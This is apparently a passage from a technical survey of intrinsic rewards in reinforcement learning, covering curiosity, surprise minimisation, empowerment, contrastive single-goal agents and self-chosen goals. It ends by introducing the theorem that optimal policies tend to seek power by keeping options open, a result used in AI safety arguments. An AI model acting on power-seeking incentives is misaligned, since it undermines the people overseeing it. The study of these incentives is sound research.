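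In *Breakout*, curious agents learned to score points. Burda and colleagues explain that the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict as the ball knocks more of them out, so the agent keeps hitting bricks and scores points as a by-product. In *Pong*, the score levelled off while the episodes kept getting longer, which suggests that the agent was prolonging the rallies rather than trying to win them. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually grew so long that the emulator malfunctioned. In some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could do worse than random play, either because the score had little to do with novelty or because the agents explored poorly.

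### Whether designers put the novelty there

Burda and colleagues conjecture that an agent rewarded for prediction errors can score well because of how games are designed. Designers want to keep players interested, so they tend to put new sights along the path to success, and an agent that seeks them makes progress. This is plausible for *Super Mario Bros.*, where each new level looks different from the last, but less convincing for *Breakout*, where everything happens on one screen. There, the ball, the bricks and the reset after a lost life seem enough to explain the agent's behaviour.

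One could test the conjecture by changing only the levels of a game such as *Super Mario Bros.*, so that the main route repeats the same few screens and new scenery and enemies appear only in side passages that lead nowhere. To check that the altered levels are no harder to complete, one would also train an agent on the score. If the conjecture is right, the score-trained agent should do about as well as before, while curious agents should make much less progress.

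A second change would test the role of resets. After each death, the game could send the agent to a level it had never seen. If curious agents avoid death because the beginning of the game is familiar, they should stop avoiding death and might even seek it.

### Adding a bonus to the score

Doing better than random play is a weak test. A designer who can use the game's score as a reward will want to know whether adding a curiosity reward improves on training with the score alone. Burda and colleagues tested this in five Atari games with sparse rewards and reported an improvement in four. However, they ran only three agents per setting and saw no large differences.

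In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) compared exploration methods across 60 Atari games, using the same learning algorithm throughout: Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. Some agents explored using ε-greedy. Others received the score plus a bonus for either the forward model's error, as in Burda and colleagues' study, or the novelty of a state. One novelty bonus was N^(−1/2), where N is the estimated number of times the agent has seen similar states. Another, *random network distillation*, rewards the agent when a trained network fails to predict the output of a fixed random network, which tends to happen in unfamiliar states.

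In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with novelty bonuses averaged around 5,000 points, while ε-greedy agents did poorly. In six other games known for hard exploration and sparse rewards, the bonuses did not visibly help, and ε-greedy agents did clearly better in *Gravitar*. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped in a few and did about as much harm in others. Tuning the bonuses on five different games did not change this conclusion, and training for five times as long did not help in the hard-exploration games.

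These results are compatible with the 54-environment study, which tested only whether curiosity beats random play. They show that curiosity's success in *Montezuma's Revenge* is weak evidence of how it will perform in other games. They also show that whether a game is considered hard depends on the learner. The six games were considered hard because an early DQN agent could not reach a high score in them with ε-greedy exploration, but a stronger learning algorithm could do so with the same exploration method.

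### A source of noise

Curiosity fails when the environment contains something that nobody can learn to predict. Suppose the agent's reward is its squared prediction error, and one cell of a maze has a button that displays a random 0 or 1 at each press. The best prediction is 0.5, so every press brings a reward of 0.25, however long the model trains. If the first visit to a new cell brings 0.2 and later visits bring nothing, the agent does best to stay at the button forever. If a first visit brings 1 instead, the agent may explore the new cells, but it then does best to return to the button, because the cells it already knows bring nothing.

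Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*. Burda and colleagues had not noticed it in their games, so they built a nine-room maze to demonstrate it. The agent received a reward of 1 for getting from the first room to the last. Agents never found the goal with this reward alone, but they usually learned to reach it every time once curiosity was added. The researchers then added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. With the same task reward and learner, learning became drastically slower, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

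One remedy is to reward the agent for improvement in its forward model rather than for the model's error. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) estimate the logarithm of the model's error before its last update and subtract the logarithm of its current error. For the random screen, both errors are 0.25, so the reward is zero. If the error for a new passage falls from 0.25 to 0.05, the reward is log 5, or about 1.6. Hou and colleagues report that agents with this reward explored more of a noisy 3D maze and scored higher in noisy Atari games than agents with leading alternatives. Under idealised assumptions, they prove that the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the information gained. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but this lower bound does not guarantee that learning more always brings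 more reward.

Hou and colleagues took the idea from evidence that people monitor their own learning progress when they explore. If people also use that progress to choose where to explore, they should lose interest in noise. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a maze of 61 pictures. Participants moved between pictures by clicking one of three disks. A sequence of six pictures led towards the goals, and wrong choices led to two trap pictures. At the fourth picture, one disk led to one of 50 other pictures at random. In each of those 50, one disk always led back and the other two led to another random picture.

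Each participant had to find a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but each of them could find only one. Those who found the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep looking for a better one, while those who found the 4-franc goal did not.

The participants who had found 2 francs kept returning to the random pictures, and their searches were no shorter in the last episode than in the second. Some of those who had found 4 francs explored the random part too. Being lost does not explain this, since 30 of the 57 participants included in the analysis afterwards drew the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goal without a mistake.

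Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted learning algorithms that differed only in their intrinsic reward. The algorithm rewarded for reaching rarely visited states described most participants' behaviour better than those rewarded for information gain or surprise, which is evidence against the idea that people simply follow their learning progress. The fitted model had around 30 parameters, and they regard it as a summary of the data that may not match people's mental processes.

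The researchers point out that without the 50 random pictures, all three intrinsic rewards would have helped an agent avoid the traps and find the goal. The participants' choices would then have been much weaker evidence of which of these rewards people follow.

### Predictability

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, gave agents nearly the opposite reward. SMiRL stands for *surprise minimizing reinforcement learning*, and its reward is high when the agent is in a familiar state:

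r_t = log p_{t−1}(s_t).

Here p_{t−1} is a statistical model of the states the agent has visited so far in the episode. After each step, the program computes the reward for the new state, adds the state to the record and refits the model. The policy receives the model's parameters as input, so the agent can learn that an unfamiliar place will become familiar if it stays there.

In a quiet environment, an agent learns almost nothing useful from this reward. Suppose it stands in A1 of the ten-cell maze and nothing changes by itself. If it keeps stepping into the wall, p(A1) approaches 1 and the reward approaches log 1 = 0, which is the maximum. Now suppose that every cell except B1 is outdoors, and that outdoors the agent sees one of eight kinds of weather, drawn at random on each step. If it stays in A1, its reward settles at about log(1/8), or −2.1 per step. Walking to B1 lowers its reward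 at first, because it passes through unfamiliar cells, but the reward then rises towards 0 as it stays indoors. If episodes are long enough, the best policy is to walk to B1 and stay there. The reward and the learner are the same as in the quiet maze, so the difference in behaviour comes from the weather.

*Tetris* is disruptive in this way because pieces keep falling whatever the agent does, and careless play fills the board in ever-changing patterns. Berseth and colleagues' agents learned to clear rows, and by the end of training they played almost perfectly and did as well as agents trained on a penalty for losing. *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (Berseth, 2020) shows how the statistical model comes to predict blocks mainly in the bottom row, which encourages the agent to keep the rest of the board clear. With the same kind of reward, agents learned to dodge fireballs in the video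 game *Doom*, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff.

Curious agents did badly in the same environments. In *Tetris*, they built increasingly varied patterns of blocks and their scores fell over time, and in the cliff environment they jumped off the cliff. The environment and the learning algorithm were the same, so the intrinsic reward caused the difference in behaviour here.

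Berseth and colleagues measured how disruptive an environment is by training two agents, one to minimise surprise and the other to seek novelty using random network distillation. They compared the entropy of the states each agent visited (how varied and unpredictable they were) with the entropy under a random policy.

| Game | Surprise-minimising agent minus random | Novelty-seeking agent minus random | Sum |
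|---|---|---|---|
| *Doom* (DefendTheLine) | −43.1 | −0.3 | −43.4 |
| *Tetris* | −11.9 | 1.5 | −10.4 |
| *Space Invaders* | −10.2 | 1.9 | −8.3 |
| *Gravitar* | −26.5 | 30.8 | 4.3 |
| *Berzerk* | −2.9 | 17.2 | 14.3 |

In *Tetris*, seeking novelty hardly raises the entropy above that of random play, but an agent can reduce it a great deal. In *Berzerk*, random play already has nearly the lowest entropy an agent can achieve. Berseth and colleagues therefore expected their method to work poorly in most Atari games. The measure requires trained agents, so a designer cannot use it to choose a reward in advance.

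They also chose their main test environments for being disruptive. The results are good evidence that agents can learn purposeful play in such environments, but weaker evidence that the disruption is necessary. A direct test would be a version of *Tetris* in which a piece falls only when the agent takes an action to release it. An agent with the same reward should then leave the board empty.

Even in a disruptive environment, the agent first has to find the calm state. In a maze with pursuing enemies, agents that only minimised surprise did not explore well enough to reach a safe room. They found it when the experimenters added a bonus for rarely visited states. When the states are discrete, the reward log p is never positive, so an agent could also increase its total reward by ending the episode early, as with the constant negative rewards described earlier. The published algorithm avoids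 this by running each episode for a fixed number of steps.

### Control

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of how much an agent can influence its future, which they called *empowerment*. It is the *channel capacity* from the agent's actions to later states, meaning the largest number of bits that the choice of actions can convey about where the agent ends up:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)].

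A is an action or a sequence of actions, S′ is the state that follows, H is entropy, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing A. The first entropy measures how varied the outcomes are, and the second measures how uncertain they remain once we know the action. If each action has only one possible outcome, the second entropy is zero, and E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

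The ten-cell maze shows how this depends on the layout, if we ignore the goal and let the agent move in four directions:

| Position | Reachable in one move | Empowerment | Reachable in two moves | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, the end of a corridor | 2 states | 1 bit | 3 states | 1.58 bits |
| A3, with its door open | 4 states | 2 bits | 8 states | 3 bits |
| A3, with its door shut | 3 states | 1.58 bits | 5 states | 2.32 bits |

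An agent that starts in A1 and seeks the highest two-move empowerment will walk to the open door, even though it gets no other reward there.

This agent is only weakly drawn to a television that shows random pictures. If pressing a button shows one of 16 pictures at random and not pressing it leaves the screen dark, the agent controls only whether a picture appears, which is 1 bit. A remote control that reliably selects any of 16 channels gives it 4 bits.

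Empowerment is hard to compute in large environments, because the agent would need to find the best way of choosing its actions in every state. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, estimate it by learning *skills*, which are policies that lead to recognisably different outcomes. They train two policies together:

1. The first policy acts for 100 steps.
2. The program picks a skill at random, and the second policy follows it for the rest of the episode.
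3. A classifier learns to tell from the starting state and a later state which skill the agent followed. The second policy receives more reward the more clearly the outcome identifies the skill.
4. The average value of eight random skills in a given state is an estimate of the state's empowerment. The first policy receives this estimate as its reward, so it learns to seek states from which many different outcomes are possible.

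Ji and colleagues tested the method in a fast version of *Crafter*, a survival game with 17 actions and 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. The agents received no reward for achievements but reached 7 or 8 per episode. The best earlier result for agents with intrinsic rewards was about 5.5. Ji and colleagues report one billion training steps in the text but two billion per run in the settings, so the amount of training is not entirely clear. The count in the settings also excludes nearly as many extra simulator steps, which they used to train the classifier.

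In one episode, the first policy gathered wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. Different skills then led to making a pickaxe, building a furnace, planting a tree or defeating an enemy. Early in training, agents surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. Ji and colleagues describe these structures as houses. Agents also learned to dodge and kill enemies, as expected, since dying ends an agent's control. Agents rewarded only for surviving did not learn the more complex crafting.

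Some of this behaviour follows from the objective more directly than it seems to. In *Crafter*, the researchers measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory of 12 items. They left out health, hunger and thirst because the agent might otherwise learn skills such as lowering its own health. An agent with wood and a table can bring about more different inventories than one with nothing, so this objective fairly directly favours gathering materials and making tools, which make up many of the game's achievements. Survival and shelter are less directly connected to the objective, but placing a plant or a table also changes the inventory, so the agents may have built the "houses" partly for that reason. Training the agents in a version of the game without enemies would show whether they build for protection.

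It is also unclear how much of the score comes from seeking empowerment. One variant of the method reached more than 9 achievements, although the values it learned were no longer valid estimates of empowerment. In another, the estimates collapsed while the achievement score stayed high. Learning varied skills may by itself account for many of the achievements.

Ji and colleagues compared their method with two earlier empowerment methods, VIM and LatentGCE, on three simulated robot tasks, not on *Crafter*. In two of the tasks, a four-legged robot shared a closed arena with a ball. When empowerment covered the whole state, including the robot's joints and position, the first policy walked to the centre of the arena, away from the walls. When it covered only the ball's position, the policy walked to the ball, and the skills kicked it in different directions. The starting positions also differed,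 but the change in what counted as an outcome probably caused the difference in behaviour. Robots trained with VIM or LatentGCE hardly moved in the first task and did not reliably approach the ball in the second. Ji and colleagues had to write much of the code for these two methods themselves, so the methods may be capable of better results.

Empowerment can also reward trivial behaviour. In a continuous environment without noise, a robot could signal an unlimited number of skills through tiny changes in its joints. In some variants, the empowerment estimates rose while the robot barely moved. To prevent this in the robot tasks, the researchers added noise to the states given to the classifier, so that only larger changes counted.

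### The same room under different rewards

The formulas give different predictions for the same room:

| What the room contains | Curiosity | Predictability | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes by itself, once the agent knows the room | No preference | Staying in one place | Standing where many places are within reach |
| A button that shows random pictures | Pressing it for ever | Leaving the screen dark | Little interest |
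| A remote control that selects channels reliably | Interest until the model has learned the channels | Keeping to one channel | Staying near the remote control |

Each column fixes the reward and varies the room, while each row does the reverse, so the table shows how each affects behaviour. A designer who leaves out the score still has to choose one of these rewards, and choosing well takes some knowledge of the environment. In *Tetris*, the designer has to know that disorder arises without the agent causing it. In the nine-room maze without a television, little happens unless the agent moves, so a reward for predictability would teach it to stay in the first room.

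The designer also has to decide what counts as a surprise, a familiar state or an outcome. Burda and colleagues did this by choosing the features, and Ji and colleagues by choosing the inventory. Berseth and colleagues even specified a goal this way, by starting the statistical model with pictures of a *Tetris* board in a checkerboard pattern. The agent then began to arrange the falling pieces to match the pattern.

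## Reaching a single goal state without a reward function

A designer can also give an agent a goal by showing it one observation of the finished task and no other signal. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025) did this with a simulated robot arm in *A Single Goal is All You Need*. In one task the observation showed a block in the left-hand bin, and the arm practised with that goal from the start. It learned to move its hand, push the block and lift it before it had ever put the block in the bin.

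Liu and colleagues had expected the method to fail. Until the agent first reaches the goal, its estimates for that goal have no basis in experience, and the method does not explicitly reward exploration.

### The objective

The agent tries to spend as much discounted time as possible at the goal g. Its objective is to maximise

ρ^π(g) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = g),

where the sum runs over all time steps t from 0 onwards, and P(s_t = g) is the probability that an agent following the policy π is at g after t steps. This is one entry of the successor matrix, from the start to the goal, multiplied by 1 − γ. Suppose the goal is B1 in the ten-cell maze, and that entering B1 no longer ends the episode. The best policy gets there in five steps and then stays by stepping into a wall, so with γ = 0.9 the objective is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With the near door shut, it is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

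Liu and colleagues point out that when states are discrete, this is equivalent to the usual discounted return with a reward of 1 at g and 0 everywhere else. Naming a goal state therefore already specifies a sparse reward. "Without rewards" means the agent gets no separate reward signal, so nobody has to write a program that checks for success and sends the agent a number. Even before its first success, the agent can see from the goal observation where the block should end up, which a sparse reward would not show.

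### The critic and the actor

The method builds on *contrastive reinforcement learning*, which dates from 2022. It trains a *critic*, which scores how likely an action is to lead to a given future state, together with an *actor*, which is the policy.

The critic turns a state s and an action a into a list of 64 numbers, φ(s, a). It turns a possible future state f into another list of 64 numbers, ψ(f). These lists are the *representations*. The score is their dot product, φ(s, a)·ψ(f), which is the sum of the products of matching entries.

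To train the critic, the program picks a state and action from the *replay buffer*, a store of past experience, and looks a random number of steps ahead in the same episode. With γ = 0.99, it looks about 100 steps ahead on average. The state it finds there is the real future, f₁. The program mixes it with N − 1 states, f₂ to f_N, drawn from the futures of other examples. The contrastive loss, written here as a quantity to maximise, is the average of

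log [ e^(φ(s,a)·ψ(f₁)) / Σ_j e^(φ(s,a)·ψ(f_j)) ] − 0.01 · [ log Σ_j e^(φ(s,a)·ψ(f_j)) ]²,

where j runs from 1 to N. The fraction is the probability that the critic assigns to the real future. With two candidates and equal scores, it is 0.5. If the real future scores 2 and the other scores 0, it rises to 0.88. The second term stops the scores from drifting. Without it, adding the same amount to every score for one action would leave the fraction unchanged, so scores for different actions would not be comparable.

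For a fully trained critic,

φ(s, a)·ψ(f) = log Q(s, a, f) − log ρ(f).

Here Q(s, a, f) is the discounted probability of being in f after taking action a in state s, and ρ(f) measures how common f is among the future states in the buffer. Since ρ(f) doesn't depend on the action, the action with the highest score is the one most likely to lead to f.

The actor learns to choose such actions by maximising the average of

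φ(s, a)·ψ(f) + α H(π(· | s, f)).

The average covers states s and goals f from the buffer, and actions a that the policy π chooses in state s when its goal is f. H is the policy's entropy, which is larger when its actions are more varied, and α is a weight that the program adjusts during training.

The whole procedure is short:

1. Run one episode in which the actor always pursues g, and add it to the buffer.
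2. Update the critic with the contrastive loss.
3. Update the actor, using states that the agent actually reached as goals.
4. Repeat.

The agent therefore pursues a single goal when it collects experience, but the actor trains on many.

### Skills before the first success

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with a robot arm and on a spiral maze. They also measured how often a random policy solved each task. The last column is an average over five training runs.

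| Task | Successes of a random policy | Episodes up to the agent's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 15,895 |
| Reach the end of a spiral maze | 0 in 400,000 episodes | 11,724 |

In all three arm tasks, the agent first learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up. It also did things that didn't help with the task, such as flipping the lid over by punching it.

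The environment largely fixes the order in which the agent learns to reach, push and lift a block, because the arm cannot push a block it has not reached or lift one it has not gripped. Almost any learner that got as far as lifting would go through similar stages, so the order alone is little evidence about the method. The agent's continued progress to new behaviour without any reward for it still needs explaining.

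In Liu and colleagues' experiments, every run solved the arm tasks. In all four tasks, agents that always pursued the hard goal had considerably higher success rates than agents that practised on a human-chosen range of easy, medium and hard goals. With an easy goal near the start of the spiral, the two kinds of agent did equally well.

As the arm began to succeed, it explored less, and the number of new places it moved the object to levelled off. The arm also learned different solutions to the bin task in different runs. In one run, it slid the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it across, while in another it lifted the block and dropped it gently. The environment, goal and algorithm were the same, so these differences came from chance events in training.

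### Testing the learner

Liu and colleagues gave the same single goals to four other algorithms. Three were versions of soft actor-critic, a standard method for continuous actions. The first received a sparse reward, the second received a dense reward designed for the task, and the third combined the sparse reward with *hindsight experience replay*, which treats a state reached in a failed episode as if it had been the goal. The fourth algorithm, RIS, trained with imagined subgoals halfway to the goal. All four rarely reached the goal, except for RIS in the spiral maze. Hindsight experience replay also lets an agent learn from failed attempts at a goal, so having a goal and learning from failures are not enough to explain the contrastive method's success.

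Performance got worse when the actor trained only on the hard goal, so the method does not work by specialising the policy in that one goal. In another test, Liu and colleagues replaced the two separate representations with a single network that took the state, action and goal together. Agents that pursued only the hard goal then did worse than those that practised on a range of goals. Both groups trained with smaller batches because of memory limits, so this test is better evidence about the difference between the groups than about how much the change hurt performance overall. The result suggests that the separate representations drive the exploration, but the researchers could not explain how.

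### An implicit reward

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. They scale every representation to length 1, so scores lie between −1 and 1. Their loss also reverses the comparison, so the critic has to identify which state and action led to a given future.

Their first theorem assumes that training makes the representation of a state and action equal to the average representation of the states that follow:

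φ(s, a) = E[ψ(f)],

where f is a future state drawn with discounted probability. Taking the dot product of both sides with ψ(g) gives

φ(s, a)·ψ(g) = (1 − γ) E[ Σ γ^t ψ(s_t)·ψ(g) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ].

The right-hand side is a discounted return, multiplied by a constant. Apart from the entropy term, the actor therefore behaves as if it received a reward of

r(s) = ψ(s)·ψ(g)

in each state. This *implicit reward* is the similarity between the representation of the state and that of the goal. Unlike a sparse reward, it can take a different value in every state, so the agent has a slope to follow before its first success.

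The assumption can hold exactly only in special cases, because the average of several different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that it holds for idealised data in which no two episodes share a state. They also show that if the representations are spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions, φ(s, a) is approximately proportional to the average. This is enough because multiplying by a positive constant does not change which action is best.

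Their second theorem covers the period before the agent finds the goal. It assumes that

- ψ(g) stays fixed and g does not appear in the data;
- every representation starts as c·ψ(g) plus independent random noise, with the same non-zero c for all;
- the representations have many dimensions, the batches are large and the learning steps are small.

Under these conditions, training almost certainly ends with φ(s, a)·ψ(g) = 0 and ψ(f)·ψ(g) = 0 for every example in the data. States that the agent has visited without finding the goal thus lose their similarity to the goal.

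Training removes the part that all the representations share because it doesn't help the critic tell them apart. Suppose, for example, that every representation has a similarity of c to the goal, that each state-action pair has the same representation as its real future, and that representations of unrelated states have only their similarity to the goal in common. A matching pair then scores 1 and a mismatched pair scores c². With two candidates, the critic gives the right one a probability of 0.55 if c = 0.9 (scores of 1 and 0.81) and 0.73 if c = 0 (scores of 1 and 0).

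Together, the theorems suggest that the agent explores because the actor heads for states whose representations resemble the goal's, and if the goal isn't there, the critic's training makes those representations less similar to the goal's. Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal is an actual future state of the states along its path, so training should pull their representations towards ψ(g). Bastankhah and colleagues have no general proof of this last step and rely on experiments.

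The assumption about the starting representations also often fails in practice. For instance, the agent collects data from a new room only once it gets there, and by then the representations of earlier rooms have already changed. Experiments are then needed to test whether visited states still lose their similarity to the goal.

### Changing the representations directly

Bastankhah and colleagues tested the explanation in Four Rooms, a grid of rooms joined by doorways, and in mazes with an L-shaped or spiral wall. In one test they made the agent always move in the same compass direction. Nearly all states resembled the goal at first, but those along the agent's path gradually lost that resemblance.

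In another test, researchers moved the agent closer to the goal partway through training. The agent went to the nearest region that resembled the goal in its representation, even when the route to the real goal was shorter.

Bastankhah and colleagues also edited the representations directly. When they gave a patch in the top-right room the same representation as the goal, the agent visited that room much more often, and it often detoured through the patch even on trips that ended at the real goal. When they set the representations of a whole room to −ψ(g), the negative of the goal's representation, the agent avoided the room and found other ways to the goal. They suggest that designers could use this method to keep agents out of unsafe areas.

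These two experiments changed the representations of some states but kept the maze, the goal and the learning rule the same. The direction of exploration therefore depends on the learner's representation as well as on the reward and the environment. The detours also show that the implicit reward can lead the agent away from the best route, which potential-based shaping cannot do once the agent has learned the best policy.

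The representation depends on the environment because the critic learns it from observed transitions. In the bin task, Liu and colleagues found that the solid walls and floor of the bin stood out in the representations before the first success.

### The same pattern without a neural network

To find out whether this exploration requires a neural network, Bastankhah and colleagues built a version that stores 16 numbers for each state in a table and updates them with the contrastive rule. One test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, the puzzle has 27 states.

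Before the agent first solved the puzzle, the states it visited most came to resemble the goal least, but this relationship reversed afterwards. The same pattern appeared with four and five disks. The effect therefore does not need a neural network, although a network can help in large environments by extending what it learns about one state to neighbouring states.

The researchers then replaced the 16 numbers with a table holding one similarity score for each pair of states, keeping the same contrastive objective. The agent needed about 100 times as much experience to find the goal and ended with a low success rate. This may be because the loss changes only the scores of states that appear in the data, so the entries for the goal don't change until the agent reaches it. Q-learning has the same problem before its first reward. With a list of numbers for each state, by contrast, any change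 that helps distinguish two visited states can also change how similar they are to the goal.

However, the experimenters told the table-based agent which state each action would lead to, and they started every state with nearly the same representation, so that all of them looked like the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues compare this initialization with R-MAX, an older algorithm that treats every state as giving the maximum reward until experience shows otherwise. They report that an untrained neural network also begins with nearly identical representations. The table-based experiments show that contrastive updates can direct exploration when the agent knows where its next moves lead, but not that the same updates would be enough to learn how to control a robot arm.

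How the agent collects its experience also matters. When the agent pursued a different random goal in each episode, the states it had visited kept some of their similarity to the real goal. In another experiment, one agent learned only from the experience of a second agent. The first agent learned to succeed consistently if the second used the single-goal method, but not if the second used R-MAX.

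### Impossible goals and irrelevant novelty

The theory predicts that an agent with an unreachable goal will eventually lose interest in every state. As predicted, Bastankhah and colleagues' table-based agent covered the whole maze and then wandered at random. But Liu and colleagues' neural-network agent, also given an impossible goal, got stuck and left a fair number of states unvisited. The mazes and the learners both differed, so it is unclear which explains the different results.

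The theory also suggests that a single-goal agent is less vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem, because it is drawn to states that resemble the goal rather than to new ones. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this by giving one of the four rooms an extra coordinate that took a new random value at each step. In a separate test, the agent could control the extra coordinate but did not need it to reach the goal. They compared the single-goal agent with a PPO agent that received a reward for reaching the goal and a novelty bonus from random network distillation.

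| Share of states visited | Single-goal agent | PPO with novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary four rooms | 90% | 82% |
| Random extra coordinate in one room | 36% | 91% |
| Controllable but irrelevant coordinate | 40% | 65% |

The single-goal agent explored much less of the irrelevant space, but this made only a small difference to how often the agents reached the goal. In the ordinary maze, the single-goal agent succeeded 98 per cent of the time and the PPO agent 90 per cent. The noise reduced these rates by about 8 per cent for the single-goal agent and 11 per cent for the PPO agent. The two agents also used different learning algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of exploration.

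### Deeper networks and longer tasks

An agent's capacity can also change the behaviour it learns. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) trained contrastive agents on many goals, rather than one, using networks of 4 to 1,024 layers. Agents with deeper networks spent 2 to 5 times as long near the goal as those with 4-layer networks in robot-arm tasks, and more than 50 times as long in simulated humanoid tasks.

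Within the same environment, performance often jumped at a particular network depth instead of rising steadily. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, while with 16 it walked. In a maze where a wall blocked the way to the goal, the humanoid collapsed with 64 layers but learned to vault over the wall with 256.

*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports that other goal-reaching methods did not benefit consistently from deeper networks, and that contrastive learning was still a limiting factor with 64 layers.

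Park, Son and colleagues (2026) returned to the single-goal setting in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*. They placed a simulated four-legged robot in two large mazes and always gave it the most distant location as its goal. Of five existing methods, only contrastive learning and L3P, which plans on a graph of landmarks, had any success. This supports the original finding in a harder kind of maze, but the two studies are not fully independent, because Benjamin Eysenbach is an author of both.

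The paper's own method, C-Slerp, succeeded more often than either. It finds waypoints between the representations of the current state and the goal, and uses more of them when the goal is further away. Some moves only work one way, but the dot product of two states' representations is the same in both directions, so C-Slerp applies a learned rotation to one of the representations before comparing them.

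In the same study, plain contrastive learning did about as well as C-Slerp at stacking two cubes, but fell behind when the towers were taller or the agent had to use a gripper. C-Slerp learned to build an eight-cube tower, while two curiosity methods never built one in a billion steps.

### Agents that choose their own goals

Åström, Topp and Malec (2025), in *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning*, trained DQN agents that chose a new goal for each episode and ignored the environment's reward. The agents also learned from failed episodes through hindsight experience replay. This training is "reward-free" only in a limited sense, since the agents still receive a sparse reward based on whether they reach their chosen goal.

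The researchers compared three ways of choosing goals. One picked them uniformly at random. Another favoured places that the agent had seldom visited, giving each a weight of

1/(p + 0.01)^n,

where p is the share of all steps spent there and n sets how strongly the rule favours rare places. With n = 1, an unvisited place has a weight of 100, and one that accounts for 9 per cent of the steps has a weight of 10. The last method used the same formula, but replaced p with the gap between the agent's success rate at a goal and a target rate. It therefore favoured goals that the agent reached only some of the time.

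Åström and colleagues' agents kept the same goal until they reached it or the episode ended. *SUN* (2026) describes an agent that can also change its goal before then, if the goal's estimated value falls below what it was when the agent chose it. This rule might help an agent that is stuck pursuing a goal it can't reach.

One of the test environments was Cliff Walking, a grid of 48 cells, ten of which form a cliff. The usual reward includes a penalty of 100 for falling off. Agents that chose their own goals never received this penalty and fell more often early in training, but they settled on the best route slightly sooner than an agent trained on the reward. A fall sends the agent back to the start and delays it, so the transitions alone give it a reason to avoid the cliff.

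Frozen Lake was harder because the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. Agents that chose their own goals took two to three times as long to score about as well as the agent trained on the reward. Åström and colleagues call the training times comparable, which is generous. Favouring goals with an intermediate success rate worked worst. On slippery ice, even the best policy reaches some goals only part of the time, so the rule kept selecting goals that the agent had already learned to reach as well as possible.

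The last environment was a version of Mountain Car, in which a car rocks back and forth to build up enough speed to climb one of two hills. The agents sometimes reached the top of the harder hill but did not retain the ability. Their success at individual goals fluctuated widely during training, although their average success across goals slowly improved. Part of the difficulty was that each goal combined an exact position with an exact speed, whereas the original task requires only that the car reach the top, at any speed.

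## Rewards that lead to the same behaviour, and goals that fit the same reward

In Cliff Walking, avoiding the cliff helps an agent with almost any goal, because a fall wastes time. When many rewards favour the same behaviour like this, someone who knows only the layout can sometimes predict what an agent will do. One reward can also fit several goals during training, and the reward then doesn't determine which of them the agent will pursue in a new place.

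### Two doors and three end states

An agent stands in front of two doors. The left door leads to end state X, and the right door leads to a junction from which the agent can go to end state Y or Z. The agent stays forever in the end state it reaches, and there is no discounting, so only that state's reward matters. If we draw the rewards of X, Y and Z independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest. The left door is best only if X has the highest reward, so the right door is best with probability 2/3. With nine end states behind the right door instead of two, it would be best with probability 9/10.

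The shape of the distribution makes no difference. If the three rewards are 7, 3 and 1, there are six ways to assign them to X, Y and Z. X gets the 7 in two of these, and Y or Z gets it in the other four.

Discounting weakens the effect. Suppose the junction also has a reward, J, which the agent collects once as it passes through, while it collects the reward of its end state on every later step. Going left is worth X/(1 − γ) and going right is worth J + γ max(Y, Z)/(1 − γ), where the letters now stand for the rewards. The right door is therefore better if

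X < (1 − γ)J + γ max(Y, Z).

If all four rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the chance of this equals the average of the right-hand side, which is (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or 1/2 + γ/6. The chance is 1/2 when γ = 0, because the agent then only compares X with J, and 0.65 when γ = 0.9.

The result also depends on which differences between states can affect the reward. Suppose the room at X has a light that the agent can leave permanently on or off, and someone draws a separate reward for each case. There are now two end states behind each door, and the chance falls to 1/2. If no reward depends on the light, the chance stays at 2/3.

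### The theorem on keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) extend this counting argument to a large class of environments in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They start from any reward function and consider all its permutations, which are the ways of reassigning its values among the states. They count an action as optimal for most rewards if, for every starting function, it beats the alternative in at least as many permutations as it loses.

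The proof depends on a symmetry of the transition graph, which the doors illustrate. If a reward makes the left door strictly best, swapping the rewards of X and Y puts the highest reward behind the right door, so the right door becomes best. Different rewards remain different after the swap, so every reward that favours the left door has its own partner that favours the right door. Rewards that favour the left door can therefore never be a majority, while those that favour the right door can, because Z has no counterpart on the left.

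Turner and colleagues prove two main versions of this:

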